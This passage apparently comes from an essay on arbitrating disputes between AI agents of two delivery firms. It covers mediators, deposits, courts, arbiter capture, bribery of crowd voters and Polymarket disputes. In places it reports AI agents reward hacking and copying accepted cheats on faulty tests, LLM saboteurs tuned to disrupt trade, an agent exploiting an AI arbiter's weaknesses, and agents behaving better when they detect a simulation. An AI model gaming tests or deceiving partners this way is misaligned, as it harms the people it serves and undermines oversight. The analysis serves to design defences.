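The last row shows how much the models overrated their similarity. Their exam answers differed so much that the calculated scores led them to defect almost every time, yet they judged each other similar enough to cooperate. The best results in the table are about as good as the 70% that mediation reached in an earlier comparison, which the Cooperative AI Foundation describes and which used partly different models. When the models judged each other's personality answers from the explanations alone, they achieved 80%, the same as contracts in that comparison.

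An agent that trusts such scores is easy to cheat, because Alder could invent a 95% match and expect Birch's agent to cooperate. If the firms want to use a score, they should calculate it themselves as the share of staged cases in which both agents give the same modeled ruling. They should recalculate it whenever either firm changes its agent's model or prompt.

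## Making sure the rulings are obeyed

Suppose the regulator whom Alder and Birch chose as their arbiter settles two disputes. Both agents want the only loading bay at a depot at five o'clock, and she gives it to Birch. She also orders Alder's agent to stop moving Birch's best customers to the end of the afternoon round. Alder's agent will probably obey the first ruling even if nobody can punish it, because sending its van to the bay at five would only block both vans. But it would gain 4 by ignoring the second ruling, whatever Birch's agent does.

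The firms can find out whether a ruling needs enforcement by asking what an agent would do if it were sure that its partner would obey. If the agent's best choice would then be to obey as well, the arbiter only has to announce the ruling. Otherwise, somebody has to prevent disobedience or penalize it.

### Rulings that both sides want to follow

The dispute over the bay is a version of chicken. Each agent can wait or drive in, and if both wait, the depot staff load the two vans in turn. Alder's payoff comes first in each pair:

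| | Birch waits | Birch drives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alder drives in** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent drives in and the other waits. In the third, each agent waits with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.7.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players can do better with the help of an adviser who picks a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player only its own part. The plan is called a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Here, the regulator could choose with equal probability among the three outcomes in which the vans don't block each other, giving each agent an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

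Alder's agent would obey either instruction:

- If she tells it to drive in, it knows that she has told Birch's agent to wait. Driving in brings 7 and waiting brings 6, so it drives in.
- If she tells it to wait, Birch's agent is equally likely to be waiting or driving in. Waiting brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and driving in brings (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so it waits.

The regulator could raise each agent's average payoff slightly, to 5.25, by ruling half of the time that both agents should wait. If she did so more often, an agent told to wait would be likely enough to find the bay empty that it would drive in.

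The plan works only if she tells each agent only its own instruction. If the agents heard both, each would know when the other would wait, and would drive in to get 7. Agents that merely model the regulator have this problem, because each can work out both instructions. They can still toss a shared coin to decide who drives in, but each then gets only 4.5 on average.

A simpler method is to publicly recommend one equilibrium. The economist Roger Myerson uses the term "focal arbitrator" for someone who can determine which equilibrium people play just by suggesting it. Schelling gave the example of a bystander who starts directing traffic when the lights fail at a crossroads. The bystander has no authority, but a driver signaled to stop expects the driver on the other road to go, and would rather wait than crash.

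### How much a suggestion achieves

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) tried this with 103 students. In each of about nine rounds, a student played a new, anonymous partner, and both chose between an aggressive and a passive move. An aggressive student earned $2 against a passive one, who earned nothing. Two passive students earned $1 each, and two aggressive ones lost $1 each.

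Some groups played without any recommendation. In others, a source recommended before each round which of the two players should be aggressive. The source was a spinner, a student chosen by lot, or a student who had scored well on a quiz about a recent election. The researchers told the students they were free to ignore the recommendation.

| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
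|---|---|
| None (what the spinner would have recommended) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Student chosen by lot | 74% |
| Student chosen by quiz | 76% |

Even a spinner had an effect, although everyone could see its recommendation was arbitrary. The quiz winner did better than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of student leader could easily be due to chance. Students also rated a partner's aggressive move as much less fair when the message had recommended a passive one.

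A suggestion is still a weak tool. If each student follows the message 76% of the time and partners decide independently, both follow it in only about 58% of pairs. Students also risked little by ignoring it, since none met the same partner twice.

McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, compared a game like chicken with a prisoner's dilemma. They asked 361 people to imagine that they and a stranger both claimed the same cat. Each had to insist or give in without knowing what the other would do. Half read that the law favored the stranger, but that the police and courts would do nothing and a lawsuit would cost too much. In the game like chicken, if both insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might destroy it, which both would consider the worst result. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would go to a responsible new owner, and insisting was always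 the better choice.

In the game where a clash was the worst result, mentioning the law reduced the share who insisted from 44% to 27%. In the prisoner's dilemma, mentioning it made almost no difference (66% insisted without the law and 64% with it). One would expect this if an unenforced ruling worked only by helping people coordinate. But the evidence is modest, because the dispute was imaginary and a test of whether the law's effect differed between the two games was inconclusive (p = 0.12).

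Participants who said they had chosen what they deserved seemed to ignore the law in both games. An arbiter may also struggle to persuade a party that is convinced it is right, even when a clash would hurt both sides.

Alder and Birch can rely on suggestions for loading bays, shift times and the order in which vans cross a narrow bridge, but they should not expect a suggestion to stop an agent that profits from cheating.

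### A mediator that acts for both players

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Private recommendations from an adviser don't help, because a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. As *CoopEval* points out, defection remains the dominant choice however the adviser correlates its recommendations.

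A mediator of the kind that Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed in 2009 can solve the problem, by cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for a player who delegates alone. Alder's agent then has three options, and its payoffs are:

| | Birch delegates | Birch cooperates on its own | Birch defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Alder cooperates on its own** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
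| **Alder defects on its own** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If Birch delegates, Alder does best by delegating too. If Alder defects instead, only Birch has delegated, so the mediator defects for Birch and Alder gets only 1. If Birch acts on its own, Alder gets the same from delegating as from defecting, because the mediator defects for Alder. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another option and sometimes better.

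Even a small fee can spoil this. Suppose the mediator charges 0.1 to anyone who delegates. If Birch defects on its own, Alder gets 0.9 by delegating and 1 by defecting, so Alder should delegate only if it thinks Birch is at least 10% likely to delegate too. The mediator can avoid this problem by charging only when both players delegate.

The argument also relies on the mediator always noticing who has delegated. Suppose an agent can pretend to delegate while keeping a hidden way to cheat, and the mediator misses this with probability e. On average, an honest agent whose partner cheats then gets 1 − e, and an agent that cheats on an honest partner gets 1 + 2e. Delegating honestly is the better choice only if the partner is honest with a probability above e/(1 − e). This threshold is 11% if the mediator misses one cheat in ten, and 43% if it misses three in ten. If it misses half of them, an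 agent has no reason to be honest even with a partner it trusts completely.

### Mediators designed by language models

*CoopEval* had six language models play four social dilemmas and told each model to maximize its own points. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, three players could contribute to a pot that grew by half before they shared it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers could gain by undercutting each other, and in a trust game, one player decided how much to invest with a partner who might keep the returns.

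The models designed the mediators themselves. Before each game, every player proposed a plan for what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegating players. The players then voted for as many plans as they liked, and the plan with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. They chose contracts the same way, but a contract specified payments between players for particular actions.

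The models' average scores were as follows, where 0 corresponds to everybody defecting and 1 to everybody cooperating:

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners' partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with a partner's own history only | 0.321 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
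| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

For the last column, the researchers started with equal numbers of all six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that scored well. Mediation's perfect score means that this process favored models that delegated and largely eliminated those that didn't, not that the weaker models learned to delegate.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89% of the proposed plans were sound, meaning that they made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The main reason mediation's average was not higher is that GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did not consistently delegate even under a good plan. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still chose at random in order to stay unpredictable. Alder and Birch should therefore check both that their agents can explain why they should use a mediator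 and that they actually use one.

The ranking could change with other versions of these mechanisms. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's account, the study compared particular implementations, and the voting procedure may have contributed to the success of mediation and contracts.

### A complaints court in a simulated market

Ng and Shen's simulated market, in which mediation did best, also had a version with a complaints court. Each of the 18 agents could make only one of the three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumed. Four saboteurs who always took goods without paying joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

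All agents could send messages, and seven of the eight conditions added a mechanism. The table gives the average gain per honest agent:

| Condition | First 50 rounds, without saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links to cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
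| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

A victim paid 1 to file a complaint with the court. If the public record confirmed the complaint, the cheat paid 5 and the victim received 3. If not, the victim paid another 2. A complaint was therefore worth filing only if the victim had at least a 60% chance of winning.

Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged victims from complaining, so the court rarely punished cheats. But traders who ignored the court should have done about as well as traders without one. The traders with a court fell behind most in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived, so something else must have gone wrong too. The court may have distracted agents from trading, or the result may be due to chance, since there was only one run.

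The mediator canceled or carried out trades before anybody could lose goods. If both partners delegated a trade, neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for 58% of their trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the others. They suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating, although agents may also have delegated the trades that looked risky.

They then replaced the simple saboteurs with language models and rewrote the models' instructions six times to make them more harmful. In the most damaging version, the saboteurs mentioned real trades, added accusations about a partner's motives that nobody could check, and flooded honest agents with tempting offers. This reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, to 1,350. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator still protected the trades it handled, but it could not make agents trade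 with partners they had come to distrust.

The 13.3% drop is relative to the simple saboteurs, and nobody tried the strongest attack on the other mechanisms. It is also hard to tell how much of the drop was due to chance. The first set of instructions for saboteurs raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen attribute this to the extra trading partners, but with only one run per version, it could also be random variation.

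### Why these results do not cover unforeseen defections

The mediators in both studies followed plans that specified everything in advance, so they never had to decide whether a new kind of act was unfair. In the market, for example, the mediator could only carry out a trade as agreed, split the difference or cancel it.

According to the studies, agents will often hand a decision to a third party when this protects them, and doing so can work better than complaining afterwards. But the studies don't show that a mediator would recognize Alder's scheme.

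The firms could combine a mediator with an arbiter who uses judgment. The mediator would run the planner under rules that everybody can read, and the arbiter would change the rules when a firm finds a new trick. The planner would apply the new rule to the next morning's schedule, so the arbiter would not need Alder's agent to obey. But delegating would no longer be weakly dominant in the strict sense, because neither firm could know in advance every rule the arbiter might add.

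### Repeated dealings and deposits

The easiest way to enforce a ruling on anything the mediator does not control is to threaten to end the relationship. Merchants in medieval Europe, for example, could lose access to other traders if they ignored a judgment. But the threat is only as strong as the value of the future cooperation that would be lost. In the model used earlier, a year of honest cooperation is worth 3 more to each firm than going alone. With seven months left, it is worth only about 1.75 more, so Alder would rather lose the partnership than pay a fine of 6.

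Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that relying on repetition has a further weakness. If stakes grow over time, an agent may behave honestly while they are low even if it plans to defect later. Obeying small rulings is therefore weak evidence that an agent will obey a large one.

A deposit, or bond, covers the difference. Each firm pays money to a neutral bank before the first delivery, and the bank releases it according to the arbiter's signed rulings. The bank can carry out a ruling without the loser's cooperation because the loser no longer controls the money. It is simpler for Alder and Birch to each deposit the largest fine the arbiter may impose than to deposit only what the value of their future dealings doesn't cover, because that value shrinks every month. If the largest fine is 10 and the money could earn 5% elsewhere, the deposit costs each firm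 0.5 a year, while an arbiter may be worth up to 3.

The firms should also agree on what happens after a fine. If the arbiter takes 6 from a deposit of 10, the remaining 4 is too little to deter the next serious defection. The contract could suspend a firm's use of the shared vans until it refills the deposit.

Money alone won't put Birch's customers back in the morning round, so the arbiter can order Alder to restore the old schedule. It can also take a daily charge from the deposit until the planner's logs show that the schedule is back. The charge has to exceed what Alder earns from each day of delay.

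### Courts

If a deposit runs out, the winner can go to court. The New York Convention, which more than 170 countries have joined, makes this possible across borders:

1. The winner applies to a court in a country where the loser has property, and submits the award and the arbitration agreement, with translations if necessary.
2. The loser may try to prove one of the few grounds on which a court can refuse enforcement.
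3. If the loser fails, the court treats the award as binding and enforces it by local procedures, such as seizing money from a bank account.

If Alder and Birch arbitrate at home, their own country's arbitration law normally provides a similar route.

A court is much better at collecting a fine than at supervising a route planner. It may take longer to act than the firms' partnership lasts, and it may refuse to treat an emergency order as a final award. If an agent only predicts what the regulator would advise, without asking her, there is no award to enforce. A judge might treat the agent's departure from that likely advice as a breach of contract, but would have to decide what the regulator would have said.

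Courts also act against companies and people, not software, so the contract should make each firm responsible for everything its agent does and require the firm to instruct its agent to obey the rulings. If an agent has no identifiable owner, or its owner has no property a court can reach, the agent needs a deposit from the beginning.

### Control of whatever is in dispute

An arbiter that can carry out its own ruling doesn't need the parties to obey it. Disputes over internet domain names work roughly like this. Companies that register names agree to a policy under which a panel can order the transfer of a name registered in bad faith. The registrar controls the name, so it can make the transfer without the loser's help, and it does so after ten business days unless the loser files a lawsuit.

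Alder and Birch could similarly put the disputed parts of their network under neutral control:

| Ruling | What a neutral party would have to control |
|---|---|
| Pay a fine | The deposit |
| Restore the old schedule | The route planner |
| Stop using the partner's customer data | The database and its access keys |
| Return borrowed vans | The booking system that unlocks them |
| Stop calling the partner's customers | Nothing the firms could easily hand over |

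Controlling the database works only for data that Alder's agent hasn't already copied, and the firms still need fines for the last row. The firms also have to trust the neutral party, because anyone who can rewrite the schedule to enforce a ruling can rewrite it for other reasons.

Automatic enforcement has the advantage that everybody can see how it works, but Leskelä doubts that simple devices can handle complicated agreements. Weather and other unforeseen details have nearly set off nuclear weapons by mistake. An automatic penalty for every late parcel would punish Alder even when a snowstorm caused the delay. It is safer to have the arbiter decide who was at fault, and then automate the step after the ruling.

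Leskelä also considers an arbiter that checks whether agents intend to keep their promises before anyone relies on them, which would reduce the need for punishment later. Agents might build such a system together, so that none of them could secretly bias it, and give it far more computing power than any of them has. Even much greater capability may not be enough, since people still cannot fully predict the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons. The system might also use more resources than the agents would gain from trusting each other. For now, Alder and Birch would do better to assume that they cannot read their agents' intentions, and to make cheating unprofitable.

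### When agents learn from a rejected cheat

A ruling should also discourage everyone else who hears about it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. In 17 experiments, AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to write code just to pass that test, and to report an impossible task.

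Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

One experiment came close to testing an arbiter. An AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

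Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and any cheat in the record also shows agents a method that works. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Similarly, if the arbiter ruled against Alder and explained exactly how the agent had identified Birch's best customers, agents at other depots would learn how to do it.

The study doesn't measure how often a losing party complies, because these agents were not disobeying a ruling against themselves. They also had no honest way to pass the faulty test, while Alder's agents can earn money honestly. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. The firms should therefore test how their own agents respond to a published ruling.

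A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. The arbiter should therefore warn agents about a new trick as soon as someone reports it, and suspend any gain from it until the ruling.

The habit also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. After a serious case, Alder could restart its agents and give them the new rule without the history of the scheme.

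The arbiter could also publish a short rule for all agents, such as "the planner may not use order values to set delivery times," and send its full reasons only to the people in charge at each firm. Agents would then learn less about how the arbiter decides, so its rulings would be harder to predict. Nobody has tested whether hiding a rejected cheat stops it from spreading. It is more reliable to make the cheat impossible, for example by removing order values from the data the planner receives.

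### Signs that obedience is failing

An agent rarely announces that it has stopped obeying, so the firms have to look for changes in how it responds. They can record how much each ruling takes from the loser and how long the loser takes to comply. If Alder's agent carries out every ruling that takes less than 1 from it but disputes or delays most of those that take more, the arbiter has no real control over it. The overall compliance rate could still be very high, because most rulings take little from the loser.

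The firms should also check whether the harm has stopped. Suppose the planner returns Birch's customers to the morning round, as the arbiter ordered, but the customers keep leaving at the same rate. Alder's agent may have found another way to make them leave, such as assigning them the least reliable drivers. Birch needs to watch how many customers it keeps as well as when their parcels arrive.

A falling number of complaints can be a bad sign too. If staged schemes still succeed as often as before, the firms may have stopped complaining because they no longer expect a ruling to change anything. It is also a warning sign if one side is slow to refill a deposit, if either side suddenly starts claiming that every unfavorable ruling exceeds the mandate, or if the agents make a growing share of decisions outside the mediator.

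Before a real dispute arises, the firms can use a simulated month to find the cost at which each agent begins to disobey. They can give each agent 20 rulings at each of several costs, say 1, 3 and 6. An agent that recognizes the simulation may obey more than it would in a real dispute, so the result is only an upper bound on its obedience. If an agent disobeys rulings that cost it 3 in the simulation, then before the next delivery the firms should increase the deposit or stop letting the agent make the disputed decisions.

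## Preventing and detecting capture of the arbiter

Capture means that one party gains influence over the arbiter, so that the arbiter's rulings favor that party. An agent has more reason to seek this influence when it cannot ignore the rulings. Once a neutral bank holds Alder's deposit and the arbiter can change the route planner's rules, Alder may gain more by winning over the arbiter than by any trick with delivery times.

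The simplest way for Alder to capture the arbiter is to bribe it. Alder may not need a bribe if the arbiter hopes that Alder will hire it again. Alder could also control who is appointed, or own part of the company that runs the arbiter's model or hardware. If the arbiter is an AI model, Alder's agent could search for arguments that exploit the model's weaknesses. An arbiter who takes a bribe knows about it, but in the other cases a human arbiter may sincerely feel neutral, so asking arbiters whether they are independent won't reveal much.

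### How a judge without force could keep merchants honest

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* how judges might have kept trade honest without the power to seize a distant merchant's property. Their model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

In the model, traders meet a new partner every round and never see the same one twice. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, and outsiders cannot tell who cheated. With no institution, everybody cheats, because no future partner will hear of it. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, whom they call the law merchant:

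1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who paid for the check may complain to the judge, at a further cost.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge keeps a permanent record of refusals.

Honest traders refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. Each trader also has a private reason to consult the record, because a trader who skips this check cannot complain later and so can be cheated without penalty. The fees for consulting the record pay for the judge.

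In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade brings 1, cheating an honest partner brings 7, and the check costs a third. Traders value each round at 90% of the one before (a discount factor of 0.9). Honest trade brings 2/3 per round after the check, so all future rounds together are worth 2/3 × 9 = 6, and a cheat would pay at most that much to stay in business. Cheating brings 7 − 1 = 6 more than an honest trade, so damages must cost the cheat at least 6 to deter cheating. Damages that cost exactly 6 would therefore both deter cheating and be paid. If the traders met less often, future trade would be worth less than 6, and a cheat would refuse to pay damages large enough to deter cheating.

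Alder and Birch would get little from such a record, since neither needs a new partner every week. It would be more useful in a market where thousands of agents meet only once, as long as an agent with a bad record can't return under a new name.

The judge could also use the record for extortion, by threatening to list an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can refuse if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later round. A trader would then rather miss one round of trade than give the judge the profits of all the later ones. The judge loses a fee whenever a trader refuses and stays away, so making the threat is unprofitable.

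This protection can fail because a trader could pay the bribe, cheat the next partner and leave the market for good. In the example, doing so earns 7 − 1/3 = 6.67 before subtracting the bribe, while refusing preserves future trade worth 6, so a trader would pay any bribe below 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.91, future trade is worth 6.74, and the trader would refuse even a tiny bribe.

A trader who owes damages could bribe the judge to hide the debt, then cheat again and share the proceeds with the judge. Both gain from keeping quiet, whereas a victim of extortion wants to complain. Milgrom and colleagues consider this kind of bribery the hardest corruption to prevent, and they leave the problem unsolved.

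The history behind the model is disputed. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. The mathematics still holds, but it shows only that a judge without force could sustain honest trade, not that one did so in Champagne.

### What it takes to outbid a bribe

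Suppose the arbiter is about to fine Alder 6. Alder would pay up to 6 to escape the fine, and Birch, which would receive the money, might pay as much for a fine that Alder doesn't deserve. The arbiter earns 1 per case and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future fees are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the firms detect a bribe with probability d and then dismiss the arbiter, taking the bribe costs the arbiter 9d on average. The arbiter gains nothing by taking a bribe of 6 if 9d is at least 6, so the firms must detect at least two in three bribes.

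If the arbiter's discount factor is only 0.8, perhaps because the venture may end soon, its future fees are worth 4. It would then accept a bribe of 6 even if the firms were certain to find out. They can repair this in several ways:

| Arrangement | What each corrupt arbiter could lose | Bribe available to each | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, fee of 1, discount factor 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
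| One arbiter, fee of 1, discount factor 0.8 | 4 | 6 | No rate is enough |
| The same, with a fee of 3 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| The same, with a fee of 1 and a deposit of 8 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Three arbiters, fee of 1 each, discount factor 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

With a panel, Alder has to buy two votes, so it can offer each arbiter at most 3. But the firms pay three fees, and paying all three to one arbiter would discourage bribes more. The panel partly makes up for this because a second conspirator might reveal the bribery. A deposit from the arbiter is the cheapest option in the table. At 5% interest, the firms would pay about 0.4 a year to compensate the arbiter for it.

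Capping fines also limits bribes, but the firms should look at every order the arbiter can give. If restoring the old schedule would cost Alder 15, Alder would pay a bribe of up to 15 to prevent it, whatever the cap on fines. Arbiters close to retirement have few future fees to lose, so the firms can hold back part of the arbiter's pay until a year after the last case.

An AI model has no use for money, but the company that runs it could be bribed. A company with hundreds of clients would lose far more than 9 if news of a bribe got out. An employee who can edit the model's instructions might lose only a job, so the firms should ask how many people would have to cooperate to change a ruling.

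### When only one side knows the arbitrators

The prospect of future fees keeps an arbiter honest only if both parties influence whether the arbiter is hired again. If Alder hires arbiters every month and Birch hires one only once, an arbiter who wants more work has a reason to please Alder.

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) measured something similar in American disputes between investors and their financial advisers. Nearly all brokerage contracts send such disputes to arbitration run by the industry's regulator, FINRA. FINRA applies the strike-and-rank procedure to a random list of names, and arbitrators earn money only from cases they are chosen for. The main data cover 4,699 cases between 1998 and 2019, with a median claim of $240,000.

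Awards depended heavily on the arbitrator. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim. Facts about the case explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. However, the figure was still 37% when the researchers matched arbitrators to cases at random as a check, which means that much of the increase comes from adding so many names to the calculation.

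For 536 cases, the researchers also had the lists from which the parties chose. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. This suggests that firms were better than consumers at striking names, since friendliness to the industry would not have helped an arbitrator if both sides had been equally good at it. Two other results support this. Consumers whose lawyers specialize in these arbitrations got arbitrators who gave awards about 8 percentage points higher than the arbitrators of consumers without a lawyer did. The firms' advantage also fell by more than half when FINRA limited each side to four strikes per list in 2007.

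Arbitrators who want work also have a reason to become friendlier to the side that knows their record, so striking names is only part of the problem. In a model of this competition, only the wish to be fair keeps arbitrators from all becoming as friendly to the industry as possible. Egan and colleagues, who built the model, estimate that consumers would receive $60,000 more on average if neither side had a say in the choice of arbitrator. About 60% of that comes from firms' skill at striking names and 40% from the shift of the whole pool toward the industry, which even a well-informed consumer cannot avoid.

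The $60,000 figure depends on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators would award if they didn't have to compete for work. The finding about which arbitrators get chosen is more reliable, because it compares arbitrators on the same list for the same case.

Earlier studies of arbitration, mostly between unions and employers, had found arbitrators practically interchangeable. Egan and colleagues attribute the difference to who is informed. Unions and employers both know the arbitrators, so each side strikes those who lean toward the other, and an arbitrator who wants work does best by staying in the middle. Egan and colleagues found only modest signs that firms that had been through more arbitrations got friendlier arbitrators.

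Raising the arbiter's pay discourages bribes but can make this problem worse. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce the average award by $45,000, because they would compete harder to please the firms. Alder and Birch can avoid this tradeoff by paying a fixed retainer for the whole term, which the arbiter loses only for proven misconduct. The arbiter then risks losing the retainer if it takes a bribe, and it gains nothing by favoring the firm more likely to rehire it.

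The gap in knowledge could be larger with an AI arbiter. If Alder privately runs 10,000 test cases through the candidate models and Birch runs 20, Alder will know much better which models tend to rule in its favor and which arguments are likely to succeed with each. The firms should share their test results with each other before they choose a model.

### Paying a crowd to find the truth

Another way to avoid dependence on one person is to let a crowd decide. Several schemes that do this on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, rely on focal points. Voters earn a reward if they vote with the majority. If everyone expects the others to vote for the truth, voting for the truth is the best way to earn the reward.

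In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, describes how an attacker could take over such a vote for nothing. He credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose 101 voters decide whether Alder's agent misused Birch's data, and each voter in the majority earns $1. The true answer is yes. Before the vote, Alder publicly binds itself to pay $1.10 to everyone who votes no, but only if yes wins. A voter then faces these payoffs:

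| | Most others vote yes | Most others vote no |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote yes** | $1.00 | $0 |
| **Vote no** | $1.10 | $1.00 |

Voting no pays better in both columns. If the voters care only about money, they all vote no, and Alder owes nothing because yes did not win. Alder only has to convince them that it could pay. In the worst case, 50 people vote no and lose, and Alder owes them $55. The voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because Alder has taken on the risk of failure.

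Buterin considers several repairs. Voters could put down a deposit and lose it if they are in the minority of a close vote. With a deposit of $20, Alder would have to promise more than $21 per voter and show that it had over $1,050. That keeps out poor attackers, but a rich one would still pay nothing. Each vote could instead decide who earned the reward in the previous one. But if an attacker pays to corrupt some later vote, voters in all the earlier ones have a reason to go along. The voters could also agree to split 51 to 49, so that the truth wins and the minority collects the bribe, but then each voter would rather be in the minority.

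In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) observes that many blockchain consensus systems are safe only against attackers below a certain size. He adds that Bitcoin's consensus mechanism has a similar flaw in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are not purely selfish. Voters who know each other and care about their reputations should be harder to buy than anonymous ones.

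### Polymarket's disputes

Polymarket, a prediction market, has used a crowd as its final arbiter since 2022. According to Polymarket's *Resolution* page, a proposer names the outcome of a bet and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If someone also challenges the next proposal, holders of a digital token called UMA vote after one or two days of debate, and those with more tokens have more votes.

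In March 2025, a $7 million prediction market on whether Ukraine would accept Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal resolved to yes, although nobody had confirmed a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that one token holder allegedly cast about 25% of the votes on the outcome through three wallets. Polymarket refused to refund the losers, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*.

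Other disputes that year were about what a word meant. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* describes a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. More than $160 million depended on the answer. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) covers the argument over whether Polymarket's own American platform had gone "live" when it opened to a small group of testers. Token holders voted on that question in December, with more than $59 million at stake. Neutral voters could disagree about such questions, so it is hard to tell which voters are just supporting their own bets.

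UMA's token holders approved a reform in August 2025, meant mainly to reduce premature proposals. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that only approved addresses would be able to propose outcomes. The initial list had 37 addresses, belonging to staff of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, and to users with more than 20 past proposals and over 95% accuracy. Polymarket's page still says that anyone can propose, so it is unclear how widely the restriction applies. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, and token holders still have the final vote.

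The voters' conflicts of interest became clearer in 2026. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power. More than 1,150 markets had gone to dispute by mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025.

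A voter known as Scout, whom one UMA group expelled, admitted voting on markets in which he held positions. He told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". His argument is self-serving, but small markets do have this problem, because the people who know most about a question have often bet on it.

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June a $345 million market on peace with Iran depended on whether an interim agreement was "permanent", and that nine holders controlled half of the voting power. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges the process is open to manipulation. Polymarket replies that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a UMA vote, and its founder has called the process "messy" and promised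 improvements (both are quoted in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*).

A voter with a stake in a dispute may still vote honestly, and one such voter may not change the result. In the study of contested bets mentioned at the beginning, language models working from public information nearly matched the final outcomes, so most votes probably followed the evidence. But even if an arbiter decides most small bets correctly, someone may still be able to buy its decision on a very large one.

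The obvious safeguards are to exclude voters with a stake in the outcome and to limit how many votes one person can cast. Neither works with anonymous wallets, since the same person can bet from one and vote from another. If Alder and Birch wanted a crowd to be their arbiter, they would need voters with known names.

### Control of the machine

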